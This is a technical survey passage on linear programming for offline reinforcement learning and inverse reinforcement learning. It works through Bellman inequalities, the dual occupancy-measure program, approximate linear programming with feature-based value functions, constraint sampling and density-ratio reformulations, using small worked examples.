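# Linear programming for offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning

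## Decision processes, fixed datasets and what is to be learned

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to maximise reward over time. The learner usually works by trial and error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the learner has only data collected earlier and cannot gather more. In inverse reinforcement learning, the data record how a competent demonstrator behaved, and the learner must infer the reward that would explain that behaviour.

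Both problems come up where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, give health care, digital marketing and robotics as examples. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, add that a simulator often can't replace the experiments, because it is hard to build an accurate one when patients or students are part of the environment. The obvious alternative is to learn from records of normal operation.

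Linear programming, an older and more general tool, maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Any finite sequential decision problem has an equivalent linear program. In the 2020s, several groups began applying these programs to fixed datasets, first to learn policies and then to infer rewards.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a sequential decision problem. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states. At each step the decision-maker sees the state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives $r(s,a)$ and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Both sets are finite for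 now, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, as in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory $s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots$, and the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted return

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,s_0\sim\mu_0\Big].$$

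A reward $h$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^h$ of its face value, so no return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for a process that starts in state $s$. The best achievable values, $v^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$v^*(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v^*(s')\Big\}\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The expression in braces is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest $Q^*$.

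Consider a machine that is either good or worn, with $\gamma=0.5$. The operator can run it or repair it, and every transition is certain.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | run | 1 | worn | 4/3 |
| good | repair | 0 | good | 2/3 |
| worn | run | 0.2 | worn | 8/15 |
| worn | repair | 0 | good | 2/3 |

The values $v^*(\text{good})=4/3$ and $v^*(\text{worn})=2/3$ solve the Bellman equation. Repairing a worn machine gives no immediate reward and running it gives 0.2, but repair has the higher value (2/3 against 8/15) because a good machine gives a reward of 1 at the next step.

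### Linear programs

A simple linear program is to maximise $3x+2y$ subject to $x+y\le 4$, $x\le 3$ and $x,y\ge 0$. The points that satisfy the constraints form a polygon with corners (0,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (0,4). A linear function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. The objective equals 0, 9, 11 and 8 at these corners, so the solution is (3,1).

We can also prove that 11 is the maximum without checking the corners. Adding twice the first constraint to the second gives $3x+2y\le 11$ at every permitted point. The multipliers 2 and 1 certify that 11 is optimal, and they solve a companion linear program called the dual. If the objective is instead $2x+2y$, every point on the edge from (3,1) to (0,4) attains the maximum of 8, so the whole edge is the set of solutions. This set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

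The maximum in the Bellman equation makes it nonlinear. A number is at least the maximum of a set exactly when it is at least every member of the set, which turns the equation into a list of linear inequalities.

### Four things to learn

The most familiar task is to learn a policy from logged rewards. The learner receives transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$ generated by some behaviour policy, such as a clinic's usual practice, and must return a policy whose $J(\pi)$ is close to the best possible.

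In imitation learning, the dataset contains no rewards. The learner gets trajectories of states and actions from a demonstrator, whose policy is the behaviour policy, and must return a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations but returns a reward, or a set of rewards, under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal or nearly so. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) draws examples from economics as well as engineering: workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, and expert pilots flying helicopters. An economist would use the reward to predict how people will respond to an offer they have not yet seen, while an engineer would use it to train another controller.

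The last task is to infer a reward from comparisons. An evaluator marks which of two trajectories, $\tau^1$ and $\tau^2$, they prefer, and the learner must return a reward that ranks trajectories as the evaluator does. This is the reward-learning step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models. The second step is to find a policy that scores well on the learned reward.

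### Why a fixed dataset is hard to learn from

Suppose the machine's log comes from an operator who runs it when good and repairs it when worn. This policy is optimal, but two of the four state-action pairs never occur in the data, so a learner that fits a function to the data will assign them values by extrapolation. Suppose it assigns 2 to running a worn machine, whose true value is 8/15, and gets the other missing pair right. The Bellman maximum then selects the 2, which raises the estimate for running a good machine from 4/3 to $1+0.5\times 2=2$ and the estimate for repairing a worn one from 2/3 to 1. The resulting policy never repairs. Its estimated value starting from a good machine is 2, but its true value is 1.2, less than the operator's 4/3.

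This problem is called distribution shift. The learned policy visits states and actions in different proportions from the behaviour policy, and its estimates are worst where the data are sparsest. An online learner would run the worn machine, receive the reward of 0.2 and revise the estimate. An offline learner gets no new state-action pairs to correct the error, as *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

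Actions that occur only a few times cause a similar problem. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate the effect in a problem with one state and one step, where the learner averages the recorded rewards of each action and takes the action with the highest average. Each average is unbiased, but the highest one is biased upward because it tends to belong to an action whose noise happened to be favourable. If the noise has standard deviation 1, and the log contains ten thousand records of an action worth 0.5 and one record of an action worth 0, the learner picks the worse action about 31% of the time. A million more records of the better action would barely change that.

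The learner also cannot check a finished policy by running it. In supervised learning, a held-out sample gives a reliable estimate of the error. The closest offline equivalent is importance sampling, which weights each recorded trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. Jiang and Xie give an example where this works badly, with a single state, two actions and a behaviour policy that chooses at random. Over 20 steps, only about one recorded trajectory in a million matches a given deterministic policy, and the rest get weight zero. Yet the problem is trivial, since even a modest dataset contains many samples of both actions. Methods that exploit the state structure avoid needing a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of steps, but they require assumptions about which functions can represent the values.

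Pessimism, the standard remedy, ranks actions by their estimated value minus a deduction that is larger where there is less data. In the machine's log, the two missing pairs would get the worst possible value, −2, and the learner would keep the operator's routine. Jin and colleagues proved that if the deduction is large enough to cover the estimation errors, the remaining loss depends only on how uncertain the estimates are for the states and actions the optimal policy visits.

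### The usual methods

For policies the usual method is bootstrapped regression. Fitted Q-iteration, which Jiang and Xie treat as the theoretical prototype of Q-learning with neural networks, starts from a guess $f_0$ and repeatedly solves

$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_i\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s_i',a')\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of functions that the learner can represent. The regression target contains the previous guess, which is how the false 2 spread in the machine example. Most practical methods, according to *SMAC* (2026), keep the policy close to the recorded actions, restrict which actions may enter the target, or push down the estimates for unseen ones.

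Bootstrapping can fail even when there is no choice of actions. In an example from Kang, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, every reward is zero and the discount factor is 0.99. The learner represents the values of states 1 and 2 as $\theta$ and $2\theta$, so $\theta=0$ gives the correct values. But 99% of the data come from state 1, where the current estimate is $\theta$ and the target is $0.99\times 2\theta=1.98\theta$. Each least-squares refit multiplies $\theta$ by about 1.94, so the estimates grow without limit.

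For rewards the usual method is maximum likelihood. The analyst assumes a model of how a reward produces behaviour, then looks for the reward under which the recorded behaviour is most probable. In inverse reinforcement learning the standard model is a demonstrator who chooses at random but favours better actions:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\log\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)}.$$

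The second equation is a smoothed Bellman equation: a logarithm replaces the maximum and exceeds it by at most $\log|A|$. Kang proves that two fields reached the same equations independently. Econometricians assume that the agent maximises exactly but sees private random shocks to each payoff, whereas machine learning researchers assume that the agent gets a bonus for randomness. No record of states and actions can distinguish these two assumptions.

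The classical way to fit the model, which the economist John Rust published in 1987, uses two nested loops. The inner loop solves the smoothed Bellman equation for the current reward, and the outer loop adjusts the reward to raise the likelihood. The inner loop requires $P$, which an offline learner has to estimate, and on a grid its computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Zeng and colleagues' 2023 offline version fits a transition model and penalises values that go beyond the data. Kang considers the penalty useful but finds that the method otherwise keeps the weaknesses of earlier econometric methods.

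Unlimited data would not determine the reward either. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\Phi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\Phi(s')$ to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. If $\Phi$ is 0 for a good machine and 1 for a worn one, the four rewards in the table become 0.5, 0, 0.7 and 1. Repairing a worn machine, which had a reward of 0, now has the highest reward, but the operator behaves the same way. Econometricians resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action per state in advance, which is reasonable when that action is, for example, buying an engine at a known price.

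Comparisons call for a different model. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference in total reward. As *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets it out, with $R(\tau)$ for the sum of the rewards along a trajectory,

$$\Pr(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\frac{e^{R(\tau^1)}}{e^{R(\tau^1)}+e^{R(\tau^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(\tau^1)-R(\tau^2))}}.$$

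From a worn machine, repairing and then running earns a total reward of 1, while running twice earns 0.4. An evaluator who follows the model prefers the first trajectory about 65% of the time. The learner chooses the reward that maximises the likelihood of the recorded preferences. The formula uses only differences between totals, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's total does not change the preference probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

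### What a linear program might add

Kim and colleagues criticize maximum likelihood because its nested loops require a lot of computation and its guarantees may fail when people do not choose as the model assumes. The first criticism is weaker now that a 2025 method, described by Kang, avoids the inner loop. The method fits $Q$ directly by combining the likelihood with the Bellman equation at the one action whose reward is known, though its convergence guarantee has its own conditions. The second criticism still applies, since any likelihood needs a model of how people choose.

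One attraction of linear programming is convexity, which makes every local optimum global and lets standard solvers find it. This advantage is secure when the unknowns are a table of numbers, but much less so when a neural network produces them. Certificates of optimality matter most for inferring rewards. A demonstrator's policy is optimal under a reward exactly when a certificate for it exists, and one can search for rewards and certificates together without a theory of how demonstrators err. With real data, however, the program's coefficients are estimates. A certificate then proves optimality only in the estimated problem, which may differ from the true one where data are scarce.

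Linear constraints are also a natural way to describe the many rewards that can explain the same demonstrations. Kim and colleagues return a polyhedron of rewards instead of a single estimate, and a preference comparison adds one more linear constraint. However, the demonstrations alone never exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it, so someone still has to choose a reward from the set.

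## The linear program of a decision process and its dual

### The primal program

Replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with one inequality per action gives the Bellman inequalities:

$$v(s)\;\ge\; r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Many functions satisfy these inequalities. Adding a positive constant $k$ to every value of a solution raises the left side of each inequality by $k$ and the right side by only $\gamma k$, so the result is also a solution. Of all the solutions, the optimal value function $v^*$ has the smallest value in every state.

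To prove this, let $v$ be any solution and $\pi$ any policy. Averaging the inequality at $s$ over the actions of $\pi$ shows that $v(s)$ is at least the expected first reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $v$ at the next state. The same inequality holds at the next state, so we can substitute it in, and after $H$ substitutions

$$v(s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(s_h,a_h)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]+\gamma^H\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[v(s_H)\,\big|\,s_0=s\big].$$

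The last term goes to zero as $H$ grows, because $\gamma<1$ and $v$ takes finitely many values. Therefore $v(s)\ge v^\pi(s)$. This holds for every policy, including an optimal one, so $v\ge v^*$. The function $v^*$ is also a solution, since it satisfies the Bellman equation.

Minimising a weighted sum of the values therefore finds $v^*$. With the starting distribution as the weights, this is the primal program:

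$$\min_{v}\;(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)\quad\text{subject to the Bellman inequalities.}$$

This linear program has one variable per state and one constraint per state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the objective to make it comparable to the reward of a single step.

A matrix makes the program shorter to write. Let $M$ have a row for each state $s'$ and a column for each pair $(s,a)$, with entries

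$$M(s',(s,a))=\mathbf{1}\{s'=s\}-\gamma P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{s'=s\}$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The entry of $M^\top v$ at $(s,a)$ is $v(s)$ minus the discounted expected next value, so the constraints become $M^\top v\ge r$. This is the notation of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*.

Here is an example small enough to solve by hand. There are two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and move, whose outcomes are certain. The discount factor is 0.5, the process starts in state 1, and the only reward is 1 for staying in state 2. The best plan is obviously to move once and then stay. The four constraints are

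$$v(1)\ge 0.5\,v(1),\qquad v(1)\ge 0.5\,v(2),\qquad v(2)\ge 1+0.5\,v(2),\qquad v(2)\ge 0.5\,v(1).$$

The constraint for staying in state 2 gives $v(2)\ge 2$. The constraint for moving out of state 1 then gives $v(1)\ge 1$, and $v=(1,2)$ satisfies all four constraints. The objective is $0.5\times v(1)=0.5$.

The objective puts no weight on $v(2)$, but the program still determines it because a larger $v(2)$ would push up $v(1)$. If the process started in state 2 instead, $v(1)$ could be anything from 1 to 4 without changing the objective. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the usual condition for a unique solution in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. If every state has a strictly positive weight, $v^*$ is the only solution. If some weights are zero, the optimal objective is still correct, and so are the values of the states that an optimal policy reaches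 from a starting state.

### The dual program

The previous section proved that a linear program's solution was optimal by adding up multiples of its constraints. The same thing works here. Multiply the constraint for each pair $(s,a)$ by a number $d(s,a)\ge 0$ and add them all up:

$$d^\top M^\top v\;\ge\; r^\top d.$$

If the multipliers satisfy $Md=(1-\gamma)\mu_0$, the left side is exactly the primal objective. Every such $d$ therefore gives a lower bound, $r^\top d$, on the objective of every feasible $v$. The search for the highest lower bound is the dual program:

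$$\max_{d}\;r^\top d\quad\text{subject to}\quad Md=(1-\gamma)\mu_0,\quad d\ge 0.$$

It has one variable per state-action pair and one equation per state. Written out for a state $s'$, the equation is

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The flow constraint is a conservation law. Suppose a large crowd of walkers all follow the same policy. At each step a fraction $1-\gamma$ of them leave, and an equal number of newcomers enter at states drawn from $\mu_0$. Once the share of walkers at each state stops changing, the share at $s'$ is the share who just entered there plus the share who stayed in the crowd and moved there in the last step. The flow constraint is this balance, written with $d(s,a)$ as the share of walkers who are at $s$ and taking action $a$.

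In the two-state example, with the columns in the order (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay), (2, move),

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1&0&-0.5\\0&-0.5&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1-\gamma)\mu_0=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column adds up to $1-\gamma$, which is 0.5 here. This is true of any decision process, because a pair's transition probabilities add up to 1. Adding the flow equations together therefore gives $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)=1$, so every feasible $d$ is a probability distribution over pairs, without a separate constraint to ensure it.

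### Feasible points are occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the normalised, discounted frequency with which it visits each pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty}\gamma^h\,\Pr{}^{\pi}(s_h=s,\,a_h=a).$$

The feasible points of the dual program are exactly the occupancy measures of policies. One half of the proof shows that every occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraint. The process starts at $s'$ with probability $\mu_0(s')$, and it is at $s'$ at a later step only if it was at some pair $(s,a)$ one step before and moved to $s'$. Weighting the probabilities at each step $h$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$ and summing over $h$ gives the constraint.

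For the other half, take any feasible $d$ and construct a policy from it. Let $x(s)=\sum_a d(s,a)$ and set

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{d(s,a)}{x(s)}\quad\text{wherever } x(s)>0,$$

with any choice of actions elsewhere. Substituting $d(s,a)=x(s)\pi(a\mid s)$ into the flow constraint leaves a system of linear equations in $x$ alone. The state frequencies of $\pi$ solve this system, by the bookkeeping above. No other solution exists: the difference between two solutions would have to equal $\gamma$ times its own image under the transition probabilities, which never increase its total absolute size. So $x$ is the state frequency of $\pi$, and $d=d^\pi$. MIT's *Lecture Note 16* (2004) proves the same result for long-run average cost, where it needs an extra assumption that every policy can get from any state to any other. Discounting makes that assumption unnecessary.

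Normalising $d$ also recovers a policy from a solution of the dual, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. The primal solution $v^*$ is less convenient because the learner has to look one step ahead to compare actions. This requires both $r$ and $P$, and an offline learner has neither in full. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by solving for $Q$ and $v$ in one program.

The dual objective $r^\top d^\pi$ equals $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$, so maximising it is the same as maximising the expected return. The change of variables from $\pi$ to $d$ makes the objective linear. Suppose that in the two-state example a policy moves out of state 1 with probability $p$ and always stays in state 2. Its occupancy measure puts weight $p/(1+p)$ on staying in state 2, so the objective is nonlinear in $p$, although it is linear in $d$.

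For the same reason, averaging occupancy measures is different from averaging policies. Staying in state 1 forever has $d=(1,0,0,0)$, and moving once and then staying has $d=(0,0.5,0.5,0)$. Their average is $(0.5,0.25,0.25,0)$. Normalising it gives a policy that moves out of state 1 with probability 1/3, whereas averaging the two policies gives 1/2.

The feasible set in this example is a triangle. Its third corner, $d=(0,2/3,0,1/3)$, corresponds to the policy that moves at every step. There are four deterministic policies but only three corners, because the two policies that stay in state 1 never reach state 2 and so have the same $d$. The objective is 0, 0.5 and 0 at the three corners, so the optimum is $d(1,\text{move})=d(2,\text{stay})=0.5$, with the same value of 0.5 as the primal program.

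MIT's note points out that the simplex method, a standard solver for linear programs, produces a sequence of feasible points that each correspond to a policy, and that the objective improves along the way. The simplex method is therefore a form of policy iteration, the classical algorithm that repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it.

### The duality gap and complementary slackness

Take any feasible $v$ and any feasible $d$. Their duality gap, the primal objective minus the dual one, is

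$$(1-\gamma)\mu_0^\top v-r^\top d\;=\;d^\top(M^\top v-r)\;=\;\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\Big[v(s)-r(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\Big].$$

The expression in square brackets is the slack of the constraint at $(s,a)$, the amount by which the left side of the inequality exceeds the right. Since $d$ and the slack are both nonnegative, the gap is too, a property called weak duality.

Strong duality means that the two programs have the same optimal value. It holds for any linear program that has an optimal solution, but here one can prove it directly. Take $v^*$, and let $d$ be the occupancy measure of a policy that picks a maximising action in every state. The slack is zero at each pair this policy uses, and $d$ is zero at all the others. Every term of the sum is therefore zero, and so is the gap.

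By complementary slackness, a feasible $v$ and a feasible $d$ are both optimal exactly when, at every state-action pair, the frequency or the slack is zero. An optimal policy therefore never takes an action with positive slack in a state that it visits. An unused pair can also have zero slack, which means that the action ties for best.

| Pair | Slack at $v=(1,2)$ | Optimal $d$ | $d$ if always staying | $d$ if always moving |
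|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, move | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

At $v^*$ the slack equals $v^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, the value lost by taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. Staying in state 1 delays all later rewards by one step, which halves a value of 1, so it loses 0.5. Leaving state 2 loses 1.5. A policy's total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by how often the policy incurs it. Always staying loses $1\times 0.5=0.5$, and always moving loses $\tfrac13\times 1.5=0.5$, which is consistent with both policies earning nothing.

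An inexact certificate can still be useful. For example, $v=(1.2,\,2.2)$ satisfies all four constraints and has an objective of 0.6. The policy that moves and then stays has a value of 0.5, so no policy can beat it by more than 0.1, and we can tell this without knowing $v^*$.

Both programs are also linear in the reward, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues fix a demonstrator's $d$ and treat $r$ and $v$ as the unknowns.

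### Where the programs came from

The dual program was formulated first, in Manne's 1959 working paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*. Its unknowns $x_{ij}$ are the joint probabilities that the state is $i$ and the decision is $j$. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), illustrates the method with inventory control. Manne hoped the method might be an efficient alternative to solving Bellman's equation, but he thought the connection between dynamic and linear programming was interesting regardless of its computational value.

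Manne minimized the average cost per period. D'Epenoux (1963) extended the approach to discounted costs in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*. Papers on offline learning often cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook for the modern form of the primal program. *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) also cites it, and rescales the dual by replacing $d$ with its ratio to the data distribution.

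### Approximate linear programming

Neither program is practical when there are many states. If a system has eight queues with up to 50 jobs in each, it has about 46 trillion states, and the primal program has a variable for every one. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed a way around this in 1985, which is to search only among combinations of a few chosen features:

$$v_\theta(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_k(s).$$

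The features $\phi_k$ might be the queue lengths and their squares. The unknowns are now the $K$ coefficients $\theta_k$, and the approximate linear program is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_s c(s)\,v_\theta(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad M^\top v_\theta\ge r,$$

where the positive numbers $c(s)$ are called state-relevance weights. For more than fifteen years there was almost no theory of how well this worked. De Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, supplied one. They minimise costs, so their inequalities point the other way. Everything below is in terms of rewards.

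Some choices of features leave the program with no feasible solution. This happens in the two-state example with a single feature whose values are 0.45 and 1. Setting $\theta=2$ gives $(0.9,\,2)$, which is close to the correct $(1,2)$, but every multiple of this feature violates either $v(1)\ge 0.5\,v(2)$ or $v(2)\ge 2$.

Adding a constant feature fixes this. Raising all the values by $k$ adds $(1-\gamma)k$ to every slack, so any function becomes feasible if one lifts it far enough. The amount of lifting leads to an error bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error, over all states, of the best approximation that the features allow. That approximation violates the constraints by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, so lifting it by $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is enough. Its error is then at most $\varepsilon$ plus the lift, or $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. Since the program's solution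 $\hat\theta$ does at least as well in the $c$-weighted average,

$$\sum_s c(s)\,\big|v^*(s)-v_{\hat\theta}(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\min_\theta\max_s\big|v^*(s)-v_\theta(s)\big|,$$

provided the weights add up to 1.

As de Farias and Van Roy admit, this bound is too loose to be much use. With a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 200. The maximum on the right also runs over all states, including queues of absurd length that never occur, and in a large problem it is typically huge. Their main theorem replaces the constant by a function $V$ that is positive everywhere, lies in the span of the features, and satisfies

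$$\gamma\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\;\le\;\beta\,V(s)\quad\text{for some }\beta<1.$$

They call $V$ a Lyapunov function, borrowing the term from the theory of stable systems. The condition says that the discounted value of $V$ shrinks in expectation whatever the controller does. The bound becomes

$$\sum_s c(s)\,\big|v^*(s)-v_{\hat\theta}(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\sum_s c(s)V(s)}{1-\beta}\,\min_\theta\max_s\frac{\big|v^*(s)-v_\theta(s)\big|}{V(s)}.$$

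Setting $V=1$ recovers the simpler bound, with $\beta=\gamma$. A better $V$ is large in bad, rarely visited states, so that errors there receive little weight.

One example is a queue in which an arrival is less likely than a departure and the cost is the square of the queue length $x$. The optimal value is quadratic in $x$, but the only features are $1$ and $x^2$, so the linear term is missing. The largest error and the simple bound then both grow in proportion to the size of the buffer. With $V(x)=x^2+2/(1-\gamma)$, and with $c$ equal to the long-run frequency of each queue length, the new bound stays below a fixed number however large the buffer is.

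The strength of the theorem's guarantee still depends on the features, and De Farias and Van Roy leave open how to choose them. Finding a suitable $V$ also takes some knowledge of the problem.

### Why the state weights now matter

Any positive weights give the same answer in the exact program, because $v^*$ is the smallest feasible function in every state. If the value function must be a combination of a few features, there is usually no feasible function that is smallest in every state, and lowering the value in one state means raising it in another.

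A three-state example shows this. Suppose each state leads only to itself, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and $\gamma=0.5$, so that $v^*=(0,2,2)$. If $v$ must be a straight line, $\theta_1+\theta_2x$ with $x=0,1,2$, the corners of the feasible set are $(0,2,4)$, which matches $v^*$ in the first two states, and $(2,2,2)$, which matches it in the last two. The program returns $(0,2,4)$ if the first state has a larger weight than the last, and $(2,2,2)$ if it has a smaller weight.

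In general, every feasible $v_\theta$ lies above $v^*$, so minimising $\sum_s c(s)v_\theta(s)$ is the same as minimising the $c$-weighted average error. The weights should therefore be large in the states where errors do most damage to the policy. The gap formula shows which states these are. Let $v$ be feasible, and let $\pi$ be the greedy policy, which takes the action that looks best under $v$. At the actions it takes, the slack is at most $v(s)-v^*(s)$, and so

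$$\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,\big[v^*(s)-v^\pi(s)\big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,\big[v(s)-v^*(s)\big],$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the total occupancy of state $s$. An error costs something only in a state that the resulting policy visits, in proportion to how often it goes there. The ideal weights are thus the policy's own state frequencies.

That is circular, since the policy depends on the weights. De Farias and Van Roy suggest either solving the program several times and updating the weights after each round, or guessing the weights. For a queue, weights that decay geometrically with queue length are a plausible guess, because a sensibly run queue is short most of the time.

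They tried two rates of decay on a queue with room for 49,999 jobs, where the controller chooses how fast to serve and incurs a larger penalty for faster service. The features were the powers of the queue length up to the cube.

| Weight on queue length $x$ | Average cost of the policy |
|---|---|
| proportional to $0.9^x$ | 2.92 |
| proportional to $0.999^x$ | 4.82 |
| optimal policy | 2.72 |

The slowly decaying weights gave nearly exact values and the right service rates for long queues, but the resulting policy cost 77% more than the optimum. With the fast-decaying weights, the policy chose the wrong service rates whenever the queue was long, but the queue was seldom long, and the policy cost only 7% more than the optimum. So a better approximation to $v^*$ over most of the state space can produce a much worse policy.

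A later paper by de Farias and Weber, *Choosing the Cost Vector of the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, proves that there is always a solution whose policy performs in proportion to how well the features can represent the values. For general features, this is an existence result. They give a simpler method for finding the solution when the features only divide the states into groups.

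### Constraint sampling

Features reduce the number of variables, but the program still has one constraint for every state-action pair. The remedy is to use only a random sample of the constraints. In the eight-queue network that de Farias and Van Roy tested, the program had 47 variables, and they used constraints from only 5,000 sampled states. Solving it took about three and a half minutes on a workstation of the time. Under the resulting policy, the system held an average of 136.67 jobs, compared with 153.82 under the best of three standard scheduling rules. They could not determine how far the policy was from optimal because nobody could compute the optimum.

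De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explain why so few constraints can be enough. With $K$ variables, a sample of

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{4}{\epsilon}\Big(K\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon}+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\Big)$$

constraints guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that any solution of the sampled constraints violates at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all of them, where the sampling distribution defines the fraction. The total number of constraints doesn't appear in the formula. For 35 features and $\epsilon=\delta=0.01$, it gives about 101,000, whether there are a million constraints or a trillion.

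A solution that violates few constraints can still be far from correct, because dropping a single constraint from a general linear program can move the solution arbitrarily far. De Farias and Van Roy rule this out for the approximate program by limiting the coefficients and by sampling states according to how often an optimal policy visits them, adjusted by a Lyapunov function. The extra error is then small, with a sample size that grows polynomially in the number of features and the number of actions per state. They call the dependence on an optimal policy a major weakness, since that policy is what the user is trying to find. They also note that a solution of the sampled program may fall below $v^*$ in some states, and then their bound on the policy's loss no longer applies.

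The two-state example shows why the constraints at the optimal policy's state-action pairs matter. If we delete the constraints for staying in state 1 and for moving out of state 2, which the optimal policy never does, the solution is still $v=(1,2)$. If we instead delete the constraint for moving out of state 1, the program returns $v(1)=0$. By complementary slackness, removing constraints at pairs where an optimal $d$ is zero never changes the optimal objective. In offline learning, the log determines which constraints are available, and the behaviour policy determines the distribution from which the log is sampled.

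## Density ratios, data coverage and function classes

An offline learner does not have $M$ or $d$ in the dual program, because the matrix $M$ depends on the transition probabilities and $d$ describes how often a policy that nobody has run would visit each state-action pair. The learner can use a dataset to estimate averages over the distribution that produced it, so the remedy is to rewrite the program in terms of such averages.

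### The scaled program

Suppose that each record $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$ is an independent draw, with the pair $(s_i,a_i)$ coming from a data distribution $\mu$ and the next state from $P$. (This $\mu$ is separate from the starting distribution $\mu_0$, and independence is a simplification, since real logs consist of trajectories.) Write the occupancy measure as

$$d(s,a)=w(s,a)\,\mu(s,a).$$

The density ratio $w(s,a)$ is how many times more often the new policy visits a pair than the data do. The expected reward $\sum d(s,a)r(s,a)$ is now the average of $w(s,a)r(s,a)$ over the data. To do the same for the constraints, define

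$$u(s,a)=\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad K(s',(s,a))=\mu(s,a)\,M(s',(s,a)).$$

Each column of $K$ is a column of $M$ multiplied by $\mu(s,a)$, and each entry of $d$ is an entry of $w$ multiplied by the same number. Therefore $Kw=Md$ and $u^\top w=r^\top d$, and the dual program becomes

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\;u^\top w\quad\text{subject to}\quad Kw=(1-\gamma)\mu_0.$$

This substitution is called marginal importance sampling. It gives each record a single ratio, however long the process runs, whereas ordinary importance sampling weights whole trajectories.

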